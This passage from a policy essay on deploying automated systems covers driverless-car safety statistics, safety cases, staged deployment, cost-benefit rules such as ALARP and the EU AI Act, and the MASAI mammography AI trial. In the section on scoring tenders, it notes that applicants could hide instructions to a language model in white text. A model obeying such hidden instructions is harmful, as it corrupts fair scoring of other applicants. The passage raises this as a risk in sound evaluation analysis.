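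A rough calculation supports the department's view. Assume that British drivers have one serious or fatal collision every one to two million miles. The true rate is probably lower, which would make any test longer. Suppose a company runs a pilot with 50 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year, or 1.5 million miles in total. To show that the cars were no worse than average drivers, it would need three to six million miles without such a collision, which would take two to four years. To show a 20% improvement, it would need at least 124 million miles, which would take more than 80 years.

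The department also doubts that it could set a fair benchmark. Roads differ greatly in how dangerous they are, local data are limited, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Such records would make it hard to copy Waymo's place-by-place adjustment.

These are good reasons not to require a numerical test before launch, but they are much weaker once a fleet has driven a few hundred million miles. The government could then add such a test to its yearly report, for example as a condition for letting a large fleet keep growing. It could start collecting the necessary mileage data now.

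### Safety cases

Before launch, a regulator has to rely on a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the idea to the 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale nuclear reactor, after which the nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Until then, regulators had mostly written detailed rules and checked that companies followed them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met it. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

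A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Under the UN regulation on automated driving, authorities will also examine the manufacturer's test methods and how it manages safety. To see how a safety case can stand in for billions of miles of driving, suppose a company claims that its car will almost never hit a pedestrian who steps out without warning. It might argue as follows:

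1. A pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 miles.
2. The main sensor misses 1 such pedestrian in 10,000.
3. The backup sensor misses 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives one collision every 10 billion miles. Nobody could measure that rate on the road, but the company can test each step. By the rule of three, 30,000 staged or simulated encounters without a miss would support the figure for the main sensor.

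The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that the two sensors fail independently. If heavy rain blinds both, the backup might miss half of the pedestrians that the main sensor misses, and a collision would happen every 200 million miles, 50 times as often as if the failures were independent. A safety case avoids all that driving by relying on assumptions, so a reviewer should spend most of the time on those assumptions.

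Safety cases also have a mixed reputation. Habli and colleagues note that they can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. They also acknowledge critics' point that little solid evidence shows safety cases make industries safer. AI adds another difficulty because classical safety cases, as Lee and colleagues point out, assume a system that is built to a specification and behaves the same way until somebody redesigns it. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, leaving the company's safety case out of date.

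Road data can partly make up for the limits of a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses its crash record to check whether such decisions were right. If its safety cases had been badly wrong, its crash record would probably be worse. A company without a crash record has only its safety case to rely on.

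### When nobody knows the right answer

With cars, at least everyone can recognise a crash. In much office work, nobody can say which decisions were mistakes. MARIA, the framework that Chen and colleagues designed for such cases, compares a new system with the existing process in up to three ways:

- *Predictability* is whether a system gives the same output when an evaluator repeats a question or rewords it.
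- *Capability* covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers.
- *Interaction dominance* comes from games between the systems, such as trying to change each other's mind.

An evaluator picks the comparisons that suit the task, runs both systems on the same material, and looks closely at where they differ.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on their example of a language model that would replace one of two people scoring applications, such as tenders. They had the model score each application ten times, and then again with the text reworded or reordered. The model and the human reviewers were each consistent with themselves, but the model tended to score at a different level from the humans. The model was slightly more sensitive to wording. It agreed with the human reviewers only moderately, and generally less than they agreed with each other. Using it saved time and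 changed how often a third reviewer had to step in, and its scores may have slightly favoured large suppliers. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these results, so it is hard to tell how much the differences would matter in practice.

The lower agreement might not count against the model, because agreement shows only that the new process resembles the old one, which is reassuring only if the old one was good. Suppose that two people judge 100 tenders and make the same 20 mistakes because glossy documents impress them both. The model gets 15 of those 20 right and makes 5 mistakes on the other 80. It agrees with the people on only 80 tenders, but it makes 10 mistakes and they make 20. A second model, trained to copy their past scores, could agree with them on all 100 tenders and repeat all 20 mistakes.

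MARIA assumes that the human process has tolerable risk and that the AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm existing safeguards. The second assumption is doubtful in this example, since Chen and colleagues warn that an applicant could hide instructions to the model in a tender. Human reviewers would not follow instructions hidden in white text on a white background, so this risk is new.

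The comparison is still useful for deciding which cases to send for expensive expert review. In the example with 100 tenders, experts could study the 20 on which the people and the first model disagree. They would find 20 of the 25 tenders that the people, the model or both got wrong. They would miss the 5 that both got wrong, so they should also check a random sample of the rest.

### Burden of proof and staged deployment

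The burden of proof should initially fall on whoever wants to deploy the system. The developer can run the tests and will make money if the system succeeds. As with single-pilot cockpits, the developer should not gain from leaving questions unanswered.

But a developer cannot prove everything in advance. If a regulator demanded statistical proof of fewer deaths before allowing paying passengers, driverless cars would never carry any. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. They also recommend that regulators review their rules on a schedule and change them as evidence comes in.

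Staged deployment makes this practical by requiring more evidence when a bad system could do more harm. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The table uses that rate and a hypothetical car that is three times as dangerous.

| Miles driven so far | Serious crashes expected from people | Serious crashes expected from the dangerous car | Highest plausible rate if there have been none |
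|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.6 | 14 times the human rate |
| 5 million | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3 times the human rate |
| 15 million | 3.2 | 9.5 | About the human rate |

The dangerous car has about a 4% chance of reaching 5 million miles without a serious crash. If the regulator stops it at 5 million miles, it will have caused about two more serious crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. If the regulator had let it drive a billion miles in a single stage, it would have caused 420 more. A sound safety case and a small fleet are enough for the first stage, and each later stage should require a driving record from the stage before.

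The regulator has to fix the stages and pass marks in advance. If it checks the figures every week and approves the car the first time they look good, an unsafe car has many chances to pass by luck. The regulator should also require companies to report mileage as a condition of the permit. A company in the United States can now expand without telling anyone how far its cars have driven, so nobody outside the company can check whether its record justifies the expansion.

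As a system's safety record grows, some of the burden of proof should shift from the company to those who want to stop the system. Anyone who wanted to stop Waymo's existing service today would need a specific reason, such as a faulty update or a type of crash that is becoming more common. Waymo should still have to show that its old record applies to a snowy city or a redesigned car.

This approach depends on harm appearing quickly, while the deployment is still small. A car crash is obvious within seconds, but if a hospital uses software to read breast scans, a tumour the software misses may not come to light for two years. By then the hospital may have expanded the trial several times based on a misleadingly clean record. It would do better to have radiologists reread a sample of the scans the software passed as healthy, and wait for their findings before each expansion.

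## The cost of waiting for a safer system

Waiting for better evidence or a better machine can also lead to deaths. If the hospital's software already finds more tumours than its radiologists, every month of delay before the next expansion leaves some patients relying on radiologists who miss more. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours light regulation, made this point to NHTSA when the agency proposed a policy on automated vehicles. More than 35,000 people were dying on American roads each year, and the think tank feared the policy would increase that number by slowing the technology down.

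People can object to nearly any precaution by arguing that people will die during the delay. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) discusses this objection to ethics research on driverless cars, since research that slows automation indirectly harms those who die in the meantime. To judge a particular delay, we need to estimate how many people it would harm in this way.

### RAND's model of early and late deployment

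Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made such estimates in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies, which would allow driverless cars to be sold to the public once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user has to supply the assumptions: how fast travel grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when driverless cars arrive and how widely they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether makers can upgrade cars already sold. Kalra and Groves ran the model on about 500 combinations of these assumptions.

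Over about 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions. Over 30 years, waiting led to a similar number of deaths at best, and in some cases to over half a million additional deaths. The numbers were similar only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

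A rough calculation suggests that much of the difference comes from getting the cars into use earlier. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths every year, and the cars' safety and share of miles both rise in straight lines to RAND's figures. Early deployment then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070 and late deployment about 430,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Suppose instead that engineers made the cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, and buyers then adopted them as fast as in RAND's late scenario. Early deployment would still save about 260,000 more lives, because the cars would already be driving 30% of all miles by 2035.

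In this version, most of the benefit of starting early comes from a head start in adoption rather than faster learning. The head start helps much less if makers can't upgrade the cars they have already sold, because a car from 2020 would then stay only 10% safer than a human driver until its owner scraps it.

(Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, the delivery-vehicle company, when the research came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.)

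### How driverless cars have spread and improved since

Driverless cars have spread far more slowly than in RAND's early scenario, and mostly as taxis rather than cars people can buy. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo reports driving just over 4 million miles a week. Figures in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) imply that Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. If driverless cars' share of miles were rising in a straight line to 80% after 40 years, it would be 12% by now. New products usually start more slowly than that, but driverless cars are still very far behind.

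Safety has improved much faster than RAND assumed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in little more than a minute. By June 2026, after 38 times that distance, Waymo put the reduction at 82%. The comparisons cover different cities and use somewhat different methods, so the small change means little. But at least for city driving in mild weather, most of the improvement in injury crashes clearly came before wide deployment, which is roughly the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

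A rule requiring self-driving cars to be 75% safer than human drivers might have done less harm than RAND's model suggests, because Waymo seems to have reached that level with a small fleet. But waiting can still do harm now, since each mile a person drives in place of a car with 80% fewer injury crashes leads to more avoidable injuries than if the car were only 10% safer. A federal demand for near-perfection cannot explain the slow spread of self-driving cars, because the federal guidelines were voluntary when RAND wrote.

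### Deploying a slightly safer machine or a more dangerous one

People often use "early deployment" to refer to two claims. The first is that society should use a machine as soon as it is slightly safer than people. The second is that society should use it even while it is more dangerous than people, because using it will make it better.

Suppose American roads have 40,000 deaths a year and self-driving cars take over 20% of the miles, on which human drivers would have caused 8,000 deaths. If the self-driving cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 800 lives a year. They pass the improvement rule from the first day, and they keep saving those lives even if the engineers learn nothing.

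A machine that is 10% more dangerous causes 800 more deaths a year, or 1,600 over two years. Suppose a later version halves the risk and so saves 4,000 lives a year. To make up for the 1,600 deaths, early deployment has to bring that version forward by 1,600 / 4,000 = 0.4 years, or about five months. If the company would have built the better version just as soon without early deployment, no lives saved offset those deaths. If early deployment has only a one-in-three chance of speeding up development, it has to bring the better version forward by more than 14 months when it succeeds.

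The figure of 40,000 deaths a year is a little high, since NHTSA estimates 16,750 for the first half of 2026. Fewer deaths would shrink the cost and the benefit equally, so the five-month result would stay the same. That result does depend heavily on how many miles the vehicles drive while they are still dangerous. In this table, the dangerous version runs for two years, and the later version always drives 20% of miles and saves 4,000 lives a year.

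| Extra risk at first | Extra deaths at 20% of miles | Must bring the better version forward by | Extra deaths at 1% of miles | Must bring the better version forward by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 2.4 months | 40 | 4 days |
| 10% | 1,600 | 4.8 months | 80 | 7 days |
| 50% | 8,000 | 24 months | 400 | 5 weeks |

A company that wants to deploy a dangerous machine to learn from it has a much better case for a small fleet than for a large one. The company may learn more slowly with a small fleet, but 1% of American driving is still about 33 billion miles a year, more than a hundred times what Waymo has driven in total.

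*The Enemy of Good* supports only the case for deploying cars that are slightly safer than people, since even its most permissive policy requires them to be 10% safer. Kalra blurred this a little when she asked, in RAND's article, whether to allow the cars on the roads "when they're like teenage drivers", because teenagers crash more than average. In HealthDay's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017), Groves said that the industry was confident it could build cars safer than the average person with its existing methods, but that near-perfect ones might require wide deployment. If he was right, nobody needs to deploy cars that are more dangerous than people. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, nevertheless suspect that the industry relies indirectly on the argument for deploying such cars when it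 cites future lives saved as a reason for light regulation.

A regulator will struggle to tell a machine that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths, and about 720 million miles to have the same chance of showing a 10% reduction in injuries. Russ Martin, who represented state highway safety officials, called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" and pointed out that nobody agreed on how to compare the cars with human drivers. A regulator who follows the 10% policy on weak evidence may unintentionally deploy a more dangerous machine.

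### Whether machines have to learn on public roads

RAND argues that a larger fleet would learn faster, because driving software improves with exposure to many kinds of road, weather and traffic, and a small test fleet encounters them slowly. This is plausible for rare events, since a fleet that drives a million miles will probably never encounter something that happens once in 50 million miles.

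Engineers can find common faults without endangering anyone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a closed track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average person. The tests also exposed dangerous situations that nobody had known the system would mishandle. Almost any test would find faults in a system this bad, so the study is less useful for learning how to find the last few faults in a good one. It does suggest that when a system drives worse than people, developers can still improve it a lot off the road. After that, it can drive in traffic with a trained person ready to take over.

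The evidence that more public driving makes automated cars safer is thin. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents with the 23.4 million miles that automated cars drove in California from late 2020 to late 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles and fell by 0.023 a month. Over four years that would be a large fall, of about 1.1, but the data are so noisy that it could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Some of the incidents also happened outside California, although the mileage covers only that state. Even a clear fall would not show whether public driving caused it, because engineers were also improving the software in other ways.

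Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, offer a way to combine deployment with waiting. In their model, a company learns about a technology both by using it more and by letting time pass. More use risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can take back, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may want to expand faster than is good for society because it doesn't bear all of the harm. They prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how fast the company may expand and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The model's assumption that expansion is irreversible is too pessimistic for robotaxis, which an operator can take off the road, but more realistic for cars that millions of people have bought.

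### Whether early accidents set the technology back

RAND's model counts deaths but doesn't account for how people react to them. Kalra warned that a backlash after a single crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), *The Enemy of Good* similarly concludes that deploying cars that are just better than average may be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. People who cite the report for the 10% figure tend to omit this conclusion.

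Even an unlikely backlash can outweigh the benefit of deploying early. Suppose the machine that is 10% safer would save 1,600 lives over two years, but one of its crashes might cause a ban that delays the much better version by three years, resulting in 12,000 more deaths. If we ignore any learning, early deployment leads to more deaths on average than it prevents once the chance of such a ban exceeds about 13%.

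So far, bad accidents seem to have hurt individual companies more than the industry. Koopman and Widen note that the 2018 death involving a self-driving Uber came after far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. Uber suspended its road tests and sold its self-driving business in 2020. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Waymo kept expanding throughout. This is somewhat reassuring, but Uber's and Cruise's fleets were small. A system that was more dangerous than human drivers and drove a fifth of all miles would kill someone about every hour.

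### Whose driving the machines replace

The saving of 800 lives a year also depends on the machines replacing average drivers. Goodall (2021) describes a machine that crashes at the average rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". If that 20% of miles came only from careful drivers with half the average death rate, those drivers would have caused 4,000 deaths over those miles. Machines that are 10% safer than average would cause 7,200, which is 3,200 more deaths a year rather than 800 fewer.

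The alternative to a self-driving car may also be a new human-driven car with automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical self-driving fleet that is 10% safer than average only because all of its cars have automatic braking, while the driving software makes them slightly more dangerous than they would be with a human driver. Keeping the automatic braking and waiting for better software would then save lives. This scenario may be realistic, since they cite an analysis of a feature that steers under human supervision, in which early users crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off.

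Robotaxis also drive many miles empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from California's official data that nearly half of Waymo's miles now carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles to replace one mile in a private car, being 10% safer per mile is far from enough to keep total harm from rising, though Waymo's injury record is good enough.

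### Whether people today may bear risks for people later

Deploying a more dangerous machine to learn from it exposes today's road users to extra risk so that later ones will be safer. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk and consider it ethically controversial.

The best reply is that present and future road users are mostly the same people. If the dangerous machine in the example makes the better version available two years sooner, it causes 1,600 deaths and then prevents 8,000. For each of some 340 million Americans, that is on average an added risk of death of about 1 in 210,000, followed by a reduction of about 1 in 42,000. Many people would accept that if they believed the forecast. A woman of 90 might reasonably refuse, and so might the residents of a test city if the improved cars were going to be sold elsewhere.

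The forecast is the weak part, since the extra deaths come before the benefits and the company that profits from deployment usually makes the prediction. Koopman and Widen therefore ask how far to discount later benefits for the chance that they never arrive. A regulator could also make the company commit to a deadline for making its machine at least as safe as people, and withdraw the permit if the company misses the deadline. In the example, stopping after six months would limit the loss to 400 lives, or to 20 if the machines drove only 1% of miles.

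## When efficiency may be set against safety

A deadline makes sense for a machine that its maker expects to improve. Other machines will never be as safe as what they replace, and their only advantage is that they save money, time or labour. Under the trade-off rule, an organisation may use such a machine if it saves enough.

Societies routinely trade some safety for efficiency. A country could prevent most of its road deaths by limiting every car to 15 miles an hour, but no country does, because travel would take too long. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that public agencies overseeing nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation commonly decide how much risk to accept by weighing a technology's benefits against the harm it may cause. Supporters of the trade-off rule want organisations to do this weighing openly and with numbers.

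### How many deaths a saving can justify

Economists compare deaths with money by using the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and adjusts it for prices and incomes. In 2012 the figure was $9.1 million.

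The name is misleading because the $14.2 million figure describes what people will pay for small changes in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) points out that safety already affects private decisions such as which job to take and which product to buy.

With this value, the trade-off rule becomes an inequality. An organisation may deploy a less safe system if

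*efficiency benefit > added expected deaths × value of a statistical life*

For a system that saves $100 million a year, the break-even point at $14.2 million per death is about 7 deaths a year above the baseline. The system would pass with 6 additional deaths, which amount to $85 million in harm, but fail with 8, which amount to $114 million. A full analysis would also include the value of injuries, so most real systems would reach the limit before the seventh death.

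The best argument for the rule is that a regulator who refuses to put a price on safety still sets one through its decisions. If the regulator rejects the system because it would cause one extra death a year, society gives up $100 million a year to prevent that death. If better crash barriers would prevent one death for every $5 million, the same money could have prevented 20.

The value placed on a life is open to dispute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had guidance that doubled it for children, but withdrew that guidance in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). If everyone at risk from the system were a child, doubling the value would cut the break-even point from 7 deaths to 3.5.

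### The American speed limits of 1987

In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, used the change to estimate how much safety the states had exchanged for time. In states that adopted the higher limit, speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 miles an hour, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. (The figure of 125,000 hours comes from 21 states with complete data, according to Ashenfelter and Greenstone's working paper of the same title (2002).)

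At the average hourly wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. If a state knowingly accepted one more death in return for that much saved time, this figure is an upper limit on the value it placed on preventing the death.

The result is awkward for supporters of the trade-off rule. In today's money, $1.54 million is roughly $3 million, about a fifth of the current official figure of $14.2 million. To justify a death at the official figure, each of the 125,000 hours would have to be worth about $114, far more than most drivers earn in an hour. The exchange also looks poor if we count only time. Someone who dies at 40 instead of 80 loses about 230,000 waking hours, nearly twice as many as the other drivers gained.

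So the states did trade safety for time, but the trade was probably a bad one by the standard the government now applies. Legislators may not have expected a 35% rise, in which case their decision reveals little about how much they valued lives. The episode shows that voters will tolerate such a trade, but whether a particular trade is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves and how many deaths it causes.

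### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP principle weights the comparison towards safety. Under British law, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. The test comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the company must take the measure unless it can prove that the cost is too high.

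UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry copy of HSE guidance, gives the test as a formula. A company may refuse a measure if

*cost / benefit > disproportion factor*

where the factor is some number above 1. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis the factor would be exactly 1.

Suppose a freight company wants to automate its lorry depots, which would save $100 million a year and cause 5 more deaths a year. Valued at $14.2 million each, the deaths count as $71 million, so the system is acceptable under the trade-off rule. Extra sensors would prevent all 5 deaths but cost $90 million a year. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company would not buy the sensors, because they cost $19 million more than the value assigned to the deaths they prevent. Under the British test with a factor of 3, the company could refuse the sensors only if they cost more than $213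 million a year. It must therefore buy them, and automation would still save it $10 million a year with no additional deaths.

The two rules can also lead to different decisions about whether to automate at all. If the sensors cost $120 million a year, the British test would still require them, but automation would then lose money, so the company would keep its old depots. Under the trade-off rule, the company would automate without the sensors and accept the 5 deaths.

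Nobody has fixed the size of the factor, so a company cannot be sure in advance which safety measures it may refuse. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account when setting it, though it should rise with the risk. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a critique from the safety trade press, adds that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal case and predates Britain's main workplace safety law.

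The decision also depends on what counts as a cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for sites such as chemical plants, requires a company to subtract its own gains from the cost of a measure. If the sensors also prevented $30 million of damage to lorries, their net cost would be $60 million, and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require them. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) counts lost military capability as a cost, so it could refuse a safeguard that made a vehicle too slow to be useful.

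### What European law lets a company count

The EU's AI Act has stricter wording for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or public services. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". They must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Article 9 does not mention the system's benefits or the cost of a safeguard.

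This was partly a choice. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the drafts. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament proposed "technically feasible" instead, which is now in the law. Parliament also proposed that providers weigh safety measures against the system's potential benefits, and that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but neither wording is in the final law.

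Benefits may still count indirectly. The Act doesn't define "acceptable", and a provider could argue that people accept a risk because of what they get in return. A provider would probably find it harder to justify refusing a feasible safeguard merely because it was expensive. Read literally, Article 9 would require the freight company to buy its sensors even if they cost $2 billion. Courts may avoid that result, since the article covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate and calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements.

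None of this binds anyone yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Most of the technical standards meant to explain the requirements are still unfinished.

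European medical-device law also requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but only insofar as this doesn't harm the device's ratio of benefit to risk. For example, a maker need not make a scanner safer by weakening it until it misses tumours. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that Article 9 takes much of its wording from this law but omits the ratio.

Cost is treated differently. In 2010 the Commission objected to a device standard that let makers consider cost, and the standards body later clarified that Europe did not allow "economic considerations". In response, some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. This is a good argument for the British approach, because companies will weigh costs even if the law forbids it, and a regulator can check their calculations only if they are allowed to show them.

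### Trials that permit a limited loss

Medical researchers often test treatments that are cheaper or easier than the usual one and might be slightly worse. They use a *non-inferiority trial* to try to rule out any loss larger than a limit chosen in advance, called the *non-inferiority margin*.

Suppose screening by radiologists misses 2.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers choose a margin of 20%. The limit is then 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.4. A new system passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its miss rate is below 2.4. For simplicity, the table treats the 2.0 as known exactly.

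| Missed cancers per 1,000 with the new system | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 to 1.9 | Passes, and is better than radiologists |
| 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.3 | Passes |
| 2.25 | 2.15 to 2.35 | Passes, but is worse than radiologists |
| 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Fails |

The system at 2.1 passes although it is probably slightly worse than the radiologists. The system at 2.25 also passes, although it is almost certainly worse, because the loss is smaller than the researchers agreed to accept. The system at 2.0 looks as good as the radiologists but fails, because the trial was too small to rule out a loss above that limit.

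The margin also solves a problem with the parity rule. Without a margin, showing that a system is no worse than the radiologists would require showing that it is better, because the whole interval would have to lie below 2.0 to rule out any loss. Anyone who wants strict proof but is willing to accept equal safety therefore has to allow some margin, however small.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of this approach for medical AI was the MASAI trial in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but it takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the trial, which tested whether software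 could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. 172 women opted out. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on higher-scoring images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the roughly 7% that scored 10. Radiologists made every final decision. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

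The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. The margin was 20%, which Lång and colleagues say they set "considering the interplay" of workload and interval cancers. They were therefore prepared to accept somewhat more interval cancers in return for less work. They also had a safety check after 80,000 women, when they could have stopped the trial if screening with AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women.

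Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found in the full trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, later reported the trial's interval cancers.

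| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval was below 1.2.

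The results passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 10%. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1.0. The best estimate is that AI would prevent about 210 interval cancers for every million women screened, but the trial cannot rule out an increase of about 300.

### Whether anyone gave up safety

The Swedish researchers were willing to trade some safety for a lighter workload, but they don't seem to have lost any on the outcomes they measured. The trial is therefore weak evidence for the trade-off rule. It mainly shows that a system can both save labour and find more cancers.

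These results could conceal two kinds of loss. The first is *overdiagnosis*, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the other group had 355, although two random groups of this size should have had nearly the same number. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, so the AI must have found many cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, or never.

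Finding the extra cancers early would be a benefit, and treating any harmless ones would be a harm. Hernström and colleagues think most were worth finding, because they were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and because the AI did not find more of the mildest *in situ* cancers (those that have not yet invaded nearby tissue). But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which usually grows slowly. The next screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the AI only found cancers earlier, the women in its group should then have fewer of them.

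The second possible loss appears when the baseline is a hospital that uses the AI and keeps two radiologists for every woman. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, this approach raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women but saved no work. The increase was similar to MASAI's for women of the same age, which suggests that the second reader adds little once the AI is in place. But the Spanish study was much smaller than MASAI and used past patients for comparison.

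We can estimate roughly what the second reader would add. In the first part of MASAI, single readers checked about 36,800 low- and medium-scoring examinations and found 36 cancers. Double reading usually finds 10% more, so a second reader would probably have found another 3 or 4 cancers, or one for every 10,000 or so extra readings. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so finding each extra cancer would take about 200 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $40,000 per cancer. Under the British test, a hospital might struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. But if the hospital cannot hire more radiologists at any price, its radiologists would have to take those 200 hours from other patients, some of whom already have symptoms.

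### Whether lives and money can be compared

The trade-off rule concerns small risks to many people before anyone knows who will die. Many people reject it because they think no amount of money can make up for a death. That is surely right about a particular person's death, but nearly everybody accepts some exchange when the risks are of the kind the rule covers, and anyone who refused every such exchange would have to support a 15-mile-an-hour speed limit.

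The port has to decide whether to buy crane C, even if one holds that lives and money have no common unit, and even though Chen and colleagues' method would leave C and the old process unranked. Whatever it decides will imply a limit on what it would pay to prevent an injury. If it states its value openly, others can criticise it and compare it with those used elsewhere.

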